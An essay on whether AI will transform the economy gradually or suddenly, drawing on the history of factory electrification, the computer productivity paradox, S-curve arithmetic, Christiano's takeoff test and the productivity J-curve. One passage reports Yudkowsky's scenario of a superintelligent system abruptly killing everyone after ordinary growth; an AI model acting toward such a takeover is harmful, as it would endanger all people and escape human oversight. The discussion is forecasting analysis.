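# Electrification, cloud computing and AI: will AI spread gradually or arrive suddenly?

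## What the disagreement is about

Forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence will change the economy often rest on the history of earlier technologies, especially electricity. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, recalled the commercial power station that Thomas Edison opened in 1882. Jassy wrote that most people saw it as a better way to light a room and could not see that electricity would reorganise every factory, home and industry. He wrote that electricity "took 40 years to get where it was going" and that AI "appears to be moving ten times faster".

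A tenth of forty years is four years. Jassy's first piece of evidence is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which launched in November 2022 and had 100 million users two months later. Four years from that launch is November 2026, though he presumably did not mean the figure as a deadline. He was also defending a budget. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) reported that Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure.

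Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argues from the history of steam, electricity and computing that the full effects of such technologies come only after a broad reorganisation of the economy, which takes time. He allows, though, that AI's effects may arrive sooner than those of steam or electricity did. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, uses the electrification of factories in slides for a World Bank conference to illustrate why AI will spread only as organisations and business models change. Both sides can also find support in the weak productivity figures from AI's first years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, records the reply that electricity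 also produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. That reply is fair, but it only supports the view that AI's effect will eventually be large, not that it will come quickly.

Some of the confusion comes from dating the technologies from different stages. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates each technology by three milestones: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For electricity, the breakthrough is Edison's lamp and power station of 1879 to 1882, and the first usable product is the Niagara transmission line of 1896. For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition network of November 2012, the first usable product is OpenAI's language model GPT-2 of February 2019, and the mass standard is ChatGPT. Jassy therefore dates electricity from its breakthrough but AI, in effect, from its mass standard. If both are dated from their breakthroughs,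 AI was already more than thirteen years old when he wrote, a third of the way through electricity's forty years. The "ten times" figure is therefore not a measurement, though AI may still turn out to be much faster than electricity.

### General-purpose technologies and how they spread

Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology, a term from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave it three conditions in 1995: most of the economy uses the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Kishtainy contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. The third condition matters most for growth. A light bulb alone raises output per hour as it spreads, but growth slows again once everyone has one. The dynamo kept leading to new machines and new ways of organizing work, each of which brought further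 gains.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* puts AI in this class, while Kishtainy calls it a likely member. Membership implies something about how large AI's effects will be but very little about when they will come, since steam, electricity and computers are all members and their effects took different lengths of time to arrive.

Four terms distinguish the stages of the timetable. An invention is a new method, an application is a product built on it, adoption is one user's decision to use the product, and diffusion is its spread through society. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, the next version of a large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an application (the review's word is "innovation"), and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool en masse. Narayanan matches each stage with a different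 kind of evidence: benchmark scores for the method, experiments on whether the product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the last stage, in which society adapts. Many arguments about AI draw conclusions about this last stage directly from benchmark scores.

### Three positions

The slow-rollout view is that AI's large economic effects will take decades, however fast the technology improves. Its best-known defenders are Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They argue that people and institutions have to change before the benefits arrive, and that a better model does not make them change. They extend this argument to AI that improves itself, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system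 and redesigning it would not remove them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

Fast continuous takeoff is the view that AI transforms the economy within a few years, through steps that people can see as they happen. Tom Davidson built a model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them, according to the abstract that Open Philanthropy published. His answer is about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, which compares the path to the face of Mount Everest because it is continuous but very steep.

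Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also separates the speed at which capabilities grow from the speed at which AI changes the world. He expects a fast rise in capability to make a fast impact more likely, but regulation or scarce equipment could delay the impact for decades. A slow rise in capability could also have a fast impact, if delays are shorter for more advanced systems. His three-year figure concerns capability, so someone could accept it and still hold the slow-rollout view.

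Discontinuous takeoff is the view that AI jumps from modest to decisive capability with little warning. Its main proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) with Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, who defends the continuous view. Yudkowsky mainly expects world output to grow by about 5% a year until a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone. Christiano argues that a slightly worse system would come before any incredibly capable one and would already have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse system would come first, but not that its effect would be almost as large. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that nearly did, and it gave no useful power. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the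 human effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers aim at it directly, so usefulness should increase more smoothly. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that developers can increase usefulness in small steps, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Yudkowsky and the slow-rollout camp both think that bureaucracy stifles the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when most of the delay comes from approval. Both therefore predict years of ordinary economic growth, so such growth would not be evidence for either side. They disagree about whether some later system will be able to bypass these obstacles.

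### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" rather than fast if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, it doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two.) If output doubles in n years, it grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives the following scale. The two historical rows use doubling times from the *Takeoff speeds report*.

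| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 19 years (the doubling that ended in 2019) | 3.7% |
| 15 years (the shortest so far, ended 1977) | 4.7% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's slow takeoff thus includes four years of growth at an average of about 19%, roughly four times the pace of the fastest doubling on record, followed by a year at 100%. If AI instead took forty years to double world output relative to what it would otherwise have been, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year. On top of ordinary growth of 3%, output would double roughly every fifteen years, which has already happened once. Neither half of the test would apply, because the test covers only futures in which output at some point doubles within a year.

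So the word "slow" has two different meanings in this debate. In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo compares Christiano's test with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older labels, which define a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Kokotajlo also applied the test to estimates of past world output and found that it fails only before 3000 BC, most clearly between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years before it had ever doubled in four thousand. The estimates for that period are sparse, but every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, was slow in Christiano's sense.

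Passing the test does not guarantee much warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 and we start four years before AI matches it, total output runs 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4, growing by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% a year. This path barely passes the test, and only because ordinary growth in human output supplies the last percent or so. Three years before the start of the year in which output doubles, economic statistics would show only slightly better growth than usual.

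If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, total output first doubles within a year starting from the point at which AI produces an eighth of what humans do. Over the preceding four years, AI has added only about 12% to total output, so the path fails Christiano's test. Yet AI output grew at the same rate throughout, without a jump. The test therefore measures speed, and a fast continuous takeoff can pass or fail it.

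### Breadth, depth and the S-curve

Claims about how fast AI is spreading also mix two quantities. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and depth is the share of their work that they do with it. According to early figures on one of Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. For example, if 40% of workers each use a tool for 5% of their hours, it is used in 2% of all work hours. If all the other workers began using it for 5% of their hours too, the total would reach 5%, and any further rise would have to come from depth.

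Jassy's figure of 100 million users in two months measures the breadth of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized that statistic the year before he used it. It is usually compared with the growth of social networks, which start slowly because they are of little use until one's friends join, and an early rush of curious people reveals little about later growth. They noted that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. That part of their objection is weaker now, since Jassy could report more than 900 million weekly users by April 2026. Their argument that two months is too short for people, let alone firms, to change how they work has held up better. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

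To compare technologies on one scale it helps to have a formula. Adoption tends to begin slowly, speed up and then level off, and the logistic curve is the standard description:

F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which that share reaches one half, and k is the S-curve rate. Rearranging gives F/(1 − F) = exp(k(t − t0)). The left side is the ratio of adopters to eventual users who have not yet adopted. At 10% adoption that ratio is 1/9, so k(t − t0) = −ln 9. At 90% it is 9, so k(t − t0) = ln 9. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that going from 10% to 90% takes (2 ln 9)/k, or about 4.4/k, years.

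If adoption takes forty years to rise from 10% to 90%, k is about 0.11. If it takes four years, k is about 1.1. In the four-year case, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters triples every year, so adoption goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. In the forty-year case, going from 10% to 25% takes a decade.

Jassy's forty years start with the opening of a power station, when adoption was close to zero, so they include the wait before the first 10% and are not a 10%-to-90% time. F is a share of the eventual total, which nobody knows early on, because a technology that will end up in a tenth of all firms can at first follow almost the same path as one that will end up in all of them. Breadth and depth each need their own curve, with a different k and quite possibly a different ceiling.

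### What an analogy has to show

An earlier delay supports a forecast only if its cause is present again, so this arithmetic doesn't justify applying electricity's k to AI. Factory owners waited decades for the full benefit of electric motors, in large part because they had to redesign their factories around them. If firms must likewise rebuild their work around AI, the precedent applies. But if an AI system can fill a job as a new employee would, without changes to the rest of the firm (a "drop-in worker"), that cause is missing, and the forty-year delay gives no reason to expect a similar one for AI.

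Similar delays can also have different causes. Steam's gains came only after 1830, and Kishtainy reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts explains this by the fact that the industries using steam early on made up a small part of the economy. Someone who argues from steam to AI has to show that AI is also confined to a small part of the economy, which is a different claim from saying that offices are hard to reorganise.

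*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies. That is right, but it does not show that AI is an exception either, and optimists still have to show that it is. Many households could not use the internet until computers became cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI does not face this obstacle, because new capabilities reach users immediately, and they think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But habits, organisations and laws are still obstacles, and some of them hardly respond to better technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm done by failing to modernise it.

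## Factory electrification in the United States, 1880 to 1930

When people say that electricity took forty years, they usually mean in American factories. Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Edison's power station opened. In 1900 steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. By 1929 electric motors provided 78%. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives these figures and describes the change through the engineers and factory owners who made it.

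The need to redesign factories explains only part of the delay. Newer research suggests that many owners were also waiting for cheap power.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine typically turned all the machines. It drove iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. When the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or in the entire factory.

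The first factories to use electric motors replaced only the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Owners bought motors mainly where steam was awkward or expensive. Small steam engines wasted fuel, so small workshops gained from switching, as did mills that wanted to use water power from some distance away. For a large factory with coal at hand, steam was still cheaper. In 1889 the electric motors in American factories totaled just over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of 1% of the power that drove machinery.

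In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued for dividing a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers called this group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn a total of about a mile of shafting. Group drive let an owner shut down one department while the others ran. The shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings, which would have been very hard to reach with belts from a central engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

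The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. On the cost of power alone, it was at best slightly cheaper than group drive. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a group's motor only had to meet the average demand of its machines.

The main advantage of giving each machine its own electric motor was that owners could rearrange the factory, placing machines in the order in which the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere, and the rooms became cleaner and brighter. Operators could control the speed of each machine and run it while the rest stood idle, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into its existing space. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies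 and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and were more likely to have a single storey. On one floor, materials could move straight through the plant.

Manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University. These were owners' estimates, mostly from people keen enough to speak at engineering meetings, so they are probably too high. Even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

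Nobody collected statistics on how many factories used each system. Devine infers from the technical press and from the supply of suitable machines that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes. A shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

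### Why owners kept their old factories

Few manufacturers would write off equipment that still worked, with good reason. Suppose an existing steam-powered factory makes a product for $9 a unit, not counting the building, which the owner has already paid for. A new electric factory could make it for $7 a unit, but construction would add $3. The owner would be foolish to switch, because the total of $10 is more than $9. A newcomer, who has to build a factory either way, would choose electricity at $10 over steam at $12. The old technology therefore survives until the old building needs replacing.

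North Carolina's cotton mills followed a similar pattern. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state records of 714 mills between 1905 and 1926 to show that electricity became dominant among new mills before it did among all mills. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Older mills that ran on steam were more likely to switch than those that ran on water, which cost very little once the owner had installed the wheel. By 1929 North Carolina's mills bought 77% of their power from outside, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

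Another obstacle was that manufacturers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive, and one engineer complained that only a complete redesign would do. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Operators also could not easily vary the speed of the cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current. This mattered less as factories turned to specialised machines that did one job at nearly one speed. It is unclear whether the motors encouraged that specialisation or followed from it.

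### Fitting the S-curve

The economic historian Paul David made this episode famous among economists. David (1990) reported that in 1899 electric light had reached about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David (1989) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He compared dynamos with computers to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, and he warned that the parallel would have many limitations if taken literally.

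We can estimate the S-curve rate, k, from these figures if we assume that electricity would eventually have supplied all factory drive. The ratio of electric to other drive is 1 to 19 when electricity's share is 5%, and 1 to 1 when it is 50%. If that change takes twenty years, k is ln(19)/20, or about 0.15, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about thirty years. We can check this against Devine's figures for the later years.

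| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Curve with k = 0.15, reaching 50% in 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 19% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 81% |

The curve fits reasonably well, although adoption started faster than it predicts and then slowed. Calculated separately for each decade, k falls from about 0.18 to 0.12 and then 0.11. A forecaster in 1909 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would therefore have expected electrification to finish earlier than it did.

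The thirty years also exclude the sixteen years or so between the first factory motor and the 5% mark. The data count a motor that turned an old line shaft the same way as a motor on a modern machine tool, so they measure how widely electric motors spread more than how thoroughly factories changed to use them. Unit drive must have spread later, but no statistics exist to trace it.

The value of k also varied from place to place. In North Carolina, 5% of cotton mills used electricity in 1905 and 83% did in 1926, which gives a k of about 0.22 and a 10%-to-90% time of about twenty years. This measure counts any mill that used some electricity, so it isn't strictly comparable with the national one. Still, we should expect some difference in speed, because an industry with many new factories had less old plant to wear out.

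### The productivity surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to measured inputs of labour and capital) rose by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it rose by more than 5% a year. Over that decade it grew by 76% in manufacturing, compared with 22% in the whole private economy and 14% in farming.

David reports, and David and Wright repeat, that growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transportation equipment, and only because it had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. If a few unrelated inventions had caused the surge, only a few industries should have accelerated. Output per unit of capital shows a similar pattern. It fell in each of 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909 but rose in 15 of them in the 1920s, and it tended to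 rise more where electrification had gone further.

However, electricity's share of factory drive more than doubled between 1909 and 1919 without any such surge. This makes sense if the benefits came mainly from unit drive and new buildings, but it is equally compatible with some other change around 1919 having caused the surge. David and Wright themselves call a purely technological explanation inadequate.

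One such change was that power became cheaper and easier to buy. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Utilities had built large power stations with steam turbines, which were cheaper per unit of capacity than steam engines. Utilities had also largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them raise capital and join local networks into regional ones. Their rates began to fall substantially relative to other prices between about 1914 and 1917. Some utilities also offered advice. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work for free, because a motor raised output only if somebody applied it well.

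Labour also became more expensive. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The First World War stopped this migration, and laws in the early 1920s kept it low. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by raising their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. According to David and Wright, this suited the new factories, where a careless worker could disrupt a whole line. They also credit high investment in the 1920s, which gave firms a chance to build the plants that unit drive needed.

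More expensive labour alone is not a complete explanation, because industries in which output per worker rose quickly also tended to be those in which output per unit of capital rose quickly. If firms had only replaced workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen as output per worker rose.

Damron reports that David and a 2019 article by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. So even on the higher estimate, half of this famous delayed gain came from something else.

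### Britain and Japan

David and Wright compared the United States with Britain in 1999, and added Japan in a later version of the essay, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). They concluded that Britain and Japan had matched American use of electricity in manufacturing by the 1930s, with surges in productivity similar to the American one. If they are right, the case that electricity caused the American surge is stronger, and countries that adopt a technology later can get its benefits faster.

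Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, dispute this. They measured how much electricity manufacturers used per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In the early 1920s the other four countries used about as much as the United States had around 1907. By the mid-1930s they had reached the American level of 1920, so they were still about fifteen years behind. Price was probably one reason, since British manufacturers in 1935 paid about 50% more for a unit of electricity than American ones. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that both accounts could be right, because electricity may have reached most of British and Japanese industry while each worker still used relatively little of it.

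They also found no general productivity bonus from electricity across the five countries. Within Britain, data on 108 industries for 1930 and 1935 show at best a moderate link between electricity use and output per worker, but this is weak evidence because five years in the middle of a depression are a poor test of a slow-acting technology. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the American sequence of decades of preparation followed by a sudden surge is not a general law that forecasters can apply to the next technology.

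### Were the gains slow, or was adoption slow?

National statistics cannot show whether early adopters waited a long time for their gains, or gained quickly but were few. If even adopters needed decades to learn how to use electricity, a later technology could also take decades to produce gains, even if every firm adopted it quickly. If the obstacle was getting electricity, a technology without that obstacle might do so much sooner.

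Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tried to separate the two with census data from 1890 to 1940. They had only totals for each industry in large urban counties, not records of individual factories. Early utilities could not transmit power far at a reasonable cost, so counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had an advantage. Cheap power was worth more to industries that needed a lot of it, such as iron and steel. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore measured the gap in productivity growth between these industries and others in counties near hydropower, and compared it with the same gap in counties further away. This comparison cancels out anything that helped a whole county or a whole industry.

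By 1900 the gap in output per worker between an industry at the 75th percentile of power use and one at the 25th had grown 4% more near hydropower than elsewhere. By 1920 the figure was about 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. No such advantage existed in 1880. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, as earlier studies had done, the gains appeared only in 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was the high price or absence of electricity, not the need to reorganise factories. David and Wright had themselves blamed a shortage of cheap purchased power for Britain's slower productivity growth in the 1920s.

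Power-intensive industries near hydropower still reorganised, but within about ten years of electricity's arrival rather than over decades. By then they had more capital per worker, relatively fewer skilled craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations.

This is good evidence that gains could come quickly, but it does not settle how hard it was to convert an old factory, because county totals mix old factories with new ones. The number of factories did not rise noticeably near hydropower, but new electric plants could have replaced old ones, so productivity could have grown without any existing factory changing how it operated. The 4% figure for 1900 is also surprisingly high, given that motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive nationwide at the time. It is plausible only if motors were much more common near hydropower. The study was still a working paper when Fiszbein and colleagues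 revised it in April 2024.

Damron tracked individual cotton mills in North Carolina and found that when a mill adopted electricity, its output per worker rose by about 10% and its total factor productivity by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. Damron infers that the mills arranged their machines better, because they did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and extra machinery and power explain little of the gain.

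Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison does not follow the same mills over time, so the fully electrified mills may have produced more partly because they had better managers. But the result fits David and Wright's argument, because a mill that kept its old shafts would still have most of their disadvantages.

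In both studies, adopters did not have to wait decades to benefit, at least if they had cheap power and a factory that could make full use of it. Adoption was slow because many manufacturers lacked one or the other. In Damron's records for industries other than cotton, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those farther out. Corporations were also more likely to use electricity than partnerships or individual owners, mostly because they had more capital.

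The gains in Damron's cotton mills are too small to explain the productivity growth attributed to electricity in the 1920s. If no factory had benefited from electricity by 1919, and all of the electric 78% had gained 11% by 1929, like a fully electric mill, total factor productivity in manufacturing would have risen by about 9%. By the national estimates, electricity accounted for a quarter to half of the decade's growth, or a rise of between 15% and 33%. Cotton may have gained less than other industries, and Damron did find larger differences elsewhere, though from less complete records. Comparisons between factories can miss benefits that spread to everyone, such as better machine tools. The national estimates may also overstate electricity's contribution.

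### Homes and farms

Electric light took about as long as factory motors to reach 50%, even though households had no production lines to rearrange. In 1899, 8% of urban homes had it, compared with 3% of all homes, so most early users lived in towns. Damron notes that only 10% of farms had electricity in 1930, almost half a century after Edison's power station opened.

The grid explains most of this difference. A power line costs roughly as much per mile whether it serves one customer or a hundred, so utilities had good reason to connect towns first. A factory that no utility served could install its own generator, as many did before 1914, but few farms were large enough for that to make sense. Adoption statistics therefore don't distinguish farmers who would have used electricity immediately if it had been available from mill owners who had access to it but preferred to keep their steam engines.

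### Causes of delay to check against AI

The history supports seven causes of delay, listed here roughly in order of the strength of the evidence. Each comes with an observation that would suggest it also applies to AI.

1. Supply was expensive or missing. Distance from cheap power held back factories, and the lack of a line held back farms. The equivalent for AI would be firms that want to use it but cannot get enough of it at a price that makes sense.

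2. Old equipment still worked. Owners kept steam-powered factories because they had already paid for them. If existing software, contracts and staff play the same role for AI, new firms should adopt it more fully than established ones.

3. Partial adoption gained little. This is the cause that Narayanan stresses when he applies the history to AI. It is present if firms that add AI to their existing routines gain much less than firms that redesign their work around it. A drop-in worker would remove it.

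4. The change needed money in advance. Factories with more capital were more likely to electrify. With AI, smaller and poorer firms should lag because of the initial expense, even where the running costs are low.

5. Other products had to change first. Machine makers spent more than two decades adapting their tools to motors. AI would face a similar delay if it had to wait for other companies to redesign the software and equipment that it works with.

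6. Few people knew how to apply it. Engineers argued about group and unit drive for some thirty years, and utilities had to lend their own experts to customers. A shortage of specialists who can fit AI to a particular business would be comparable, unless AI systems can do that work themselves.

7. The incentive was weak until conditions changed. Dearer labour and an investment boom coincided with the surge of the 1920s. If the same holds for AI, its use should grow fastest where wages are high or workers are scarce, and in periods when firms are already investing.

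## Computers and the productivity paradox

Paul David compared computers with dynamos, so the later record of computers is a test of the electricity analogy. American firms had been buying computers for decades without any visible effect on economic growth. In the summer of 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. David answered in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed.

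### Explanations for the slump before 1995

Productivity growth had slowed as computers spread. David (2000) returned to the subject in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, ten years after his original article. By his figures, output per hour in American private business outside farming grew about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Total factor productivity grew just 0.1% a year in the last period.

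Economists offered three explanations. Statisticians might be missing some of the output, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive. David favoured the last but thought there was some truth in all three.

Mismeasurement explains less of the productivity slowdown than one might expect. If official price indexes overstate inflation, official figures understate the growth of real output. A commission led by the economist Michael Boskin had put the overstatement in consumer prices at 1.1 percentage points a year. David added all of this to the growth of total factor productivity between 1966 and 1989. That raised it to 1.14% a year, still below the 1.45% of the previous four decades, even though he assumed that the error began only in 1966. Output is also harder to measure in sectors such as finance and construction, whose share of the economy had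 grown. Two separate calculations found that this shift explained at most about 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. David thought new products might explain more, because statisticians tended to include them in price indexes only after their prices had fallen steeply. He estimated that new products might have risen from 9% to 46% of a supermarket's stock between 1975 and 1992, but he did not estimate how much growth this had hidden.

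The economist Daniel Sichel argued that computers were too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. Between 1987 and 1993, hardware earned about 0.9% of national output and software about 0.7%, while their stocks grew by 17% and 15% a year respectively. Multiplying each share by the growth rate of its stock and adding the results gives a contribution to output growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year. David replied that this may be correct but does not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

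David's own explanation was the way firms used personal computers. In the 1970s, manufacturers sold machines designed for one task, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced these machines in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible, but adapting a general machine to a particular job was expensive, and new software kept disrupting routines workers had only just learned. Many firms also kept their mainframes and used the new computers as terminals. David compared this to group drive in factories.

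### How well the forecast did

The boom arrived soon afterwards. According to official figures, US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with about 1.5% over the previous two decades (later revisions raised the very low numbers David had used for the early 1990s). Growth then fell to about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Syverson (2022) reported in the slides *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

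The boom lasted about ten years, as did the factory surge of the 1920s, so its length doesn't count against the analogy. Its timing is harder to reconcile. David estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories around 1900. The factory surge began about nineteen years later. The same interval would put the start of the computer boom around 2007, but the boom was over by then.

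Another of David's guides matches the timing of the boom better. He showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway. Computers provided 13.8% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. If this share had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 50% around 1999, in the middle of the boom. However, this estimate extrapolates seven years ahead and assumes that computers could eventually provide all of these services, which they can't while firms still need lorries and machine tools.

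David claimed less than many of his readers did. He wrote that the history of the dynamo had given a reason for patience around 1990, but did not show that a productivity surge had to come, or when. He also thought that close numerical resemblances between the dynamo and the computer were probably coincidences. On this reading, his argument held up, though it was hardly a forecast.

It is less clear whether the boom had the cause he expected. He had argued that large gains would come when firms reorganised their work around computers, and in 2000 he hoped that networks, and specialised handheld devices linked to them, would lead firms to do this. That year Sichel and his colleague Stephen Oliner estimated that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s, partly because the making of computers and chips improved faster and partly because firms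 bought more of them as prices fell. Neither requires a firm to change how it works, so although the boom came from the technology he expected, reorganisation explains at most part of it. Handheld computers became common only with the smartphone, after 2007, when productivity growth had already slowed.

### The productivity J-curve

David's account of a long transition did not say how large the hidden costs were. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model to measure them. Their starting point is the standard formula for the growth of total factor productivity:

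g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_L g_L

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K and g_L are the growth of capital and labour, and s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to each. The remainder, g_A, is productivity growth. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train people, redesign its processes and develop new products. These complementary investments build valuable know-how, but national statistics mostly omit them. While the firm is building the know-how, measured Y is too low because some of what its workers produce goes uncounted. Once the firm uses the know-how, measured K is too low because it leaves out this input, so the formula attributes the extra output to productivity.

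For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year, and move two of them to building know-how for three years. If the know-how doesn't wear out, and each worker-year spent on it adds a quarter of a unit to annual output from the fourth year, the six worker-years add 1.5 units a year.

| Year | Workers making output | Counted output | Change in measured productivity |
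|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 98 | 98 | −2% |
| 2 and 3 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 101.5 | +3.6% |
| 5 onwards | 100 | 101.5 | 0 |

Measured productivity first falls by 2% and then rises to 1.5% above its starting point, which gives the J shape. In a full set of accounts, productivity would not have changed at all. The two workers produced an asset in the first three years, and from the fourth year the firm earned a return on it. The firm gave up six units of output to gain 1.5 a year, so it recovers its costs after four years of use. (The example leaves out machines. If labour accounted for two-thirds of costs, moving 2% of it would reduce output by about 1.3%.)

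In a real economy, firms start at different times and know-how wears out, so the dip and the rise are smoother. The dip is deeper when firms invest more in know-how relative to their output. Eventually firms add know-how only as fast as the economy requires, and the error in measured growth disappears even though they keep investing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the stock market to estimate the size of the missing investment. If a firm bought computers for $1 million and its market value rose by $3 million, they would infer that it had also built about $2 million of assets that its accounts did not show. The method's weakness is that share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic or a firm gains market power, and these increases could be mistaken for the value of know-how.

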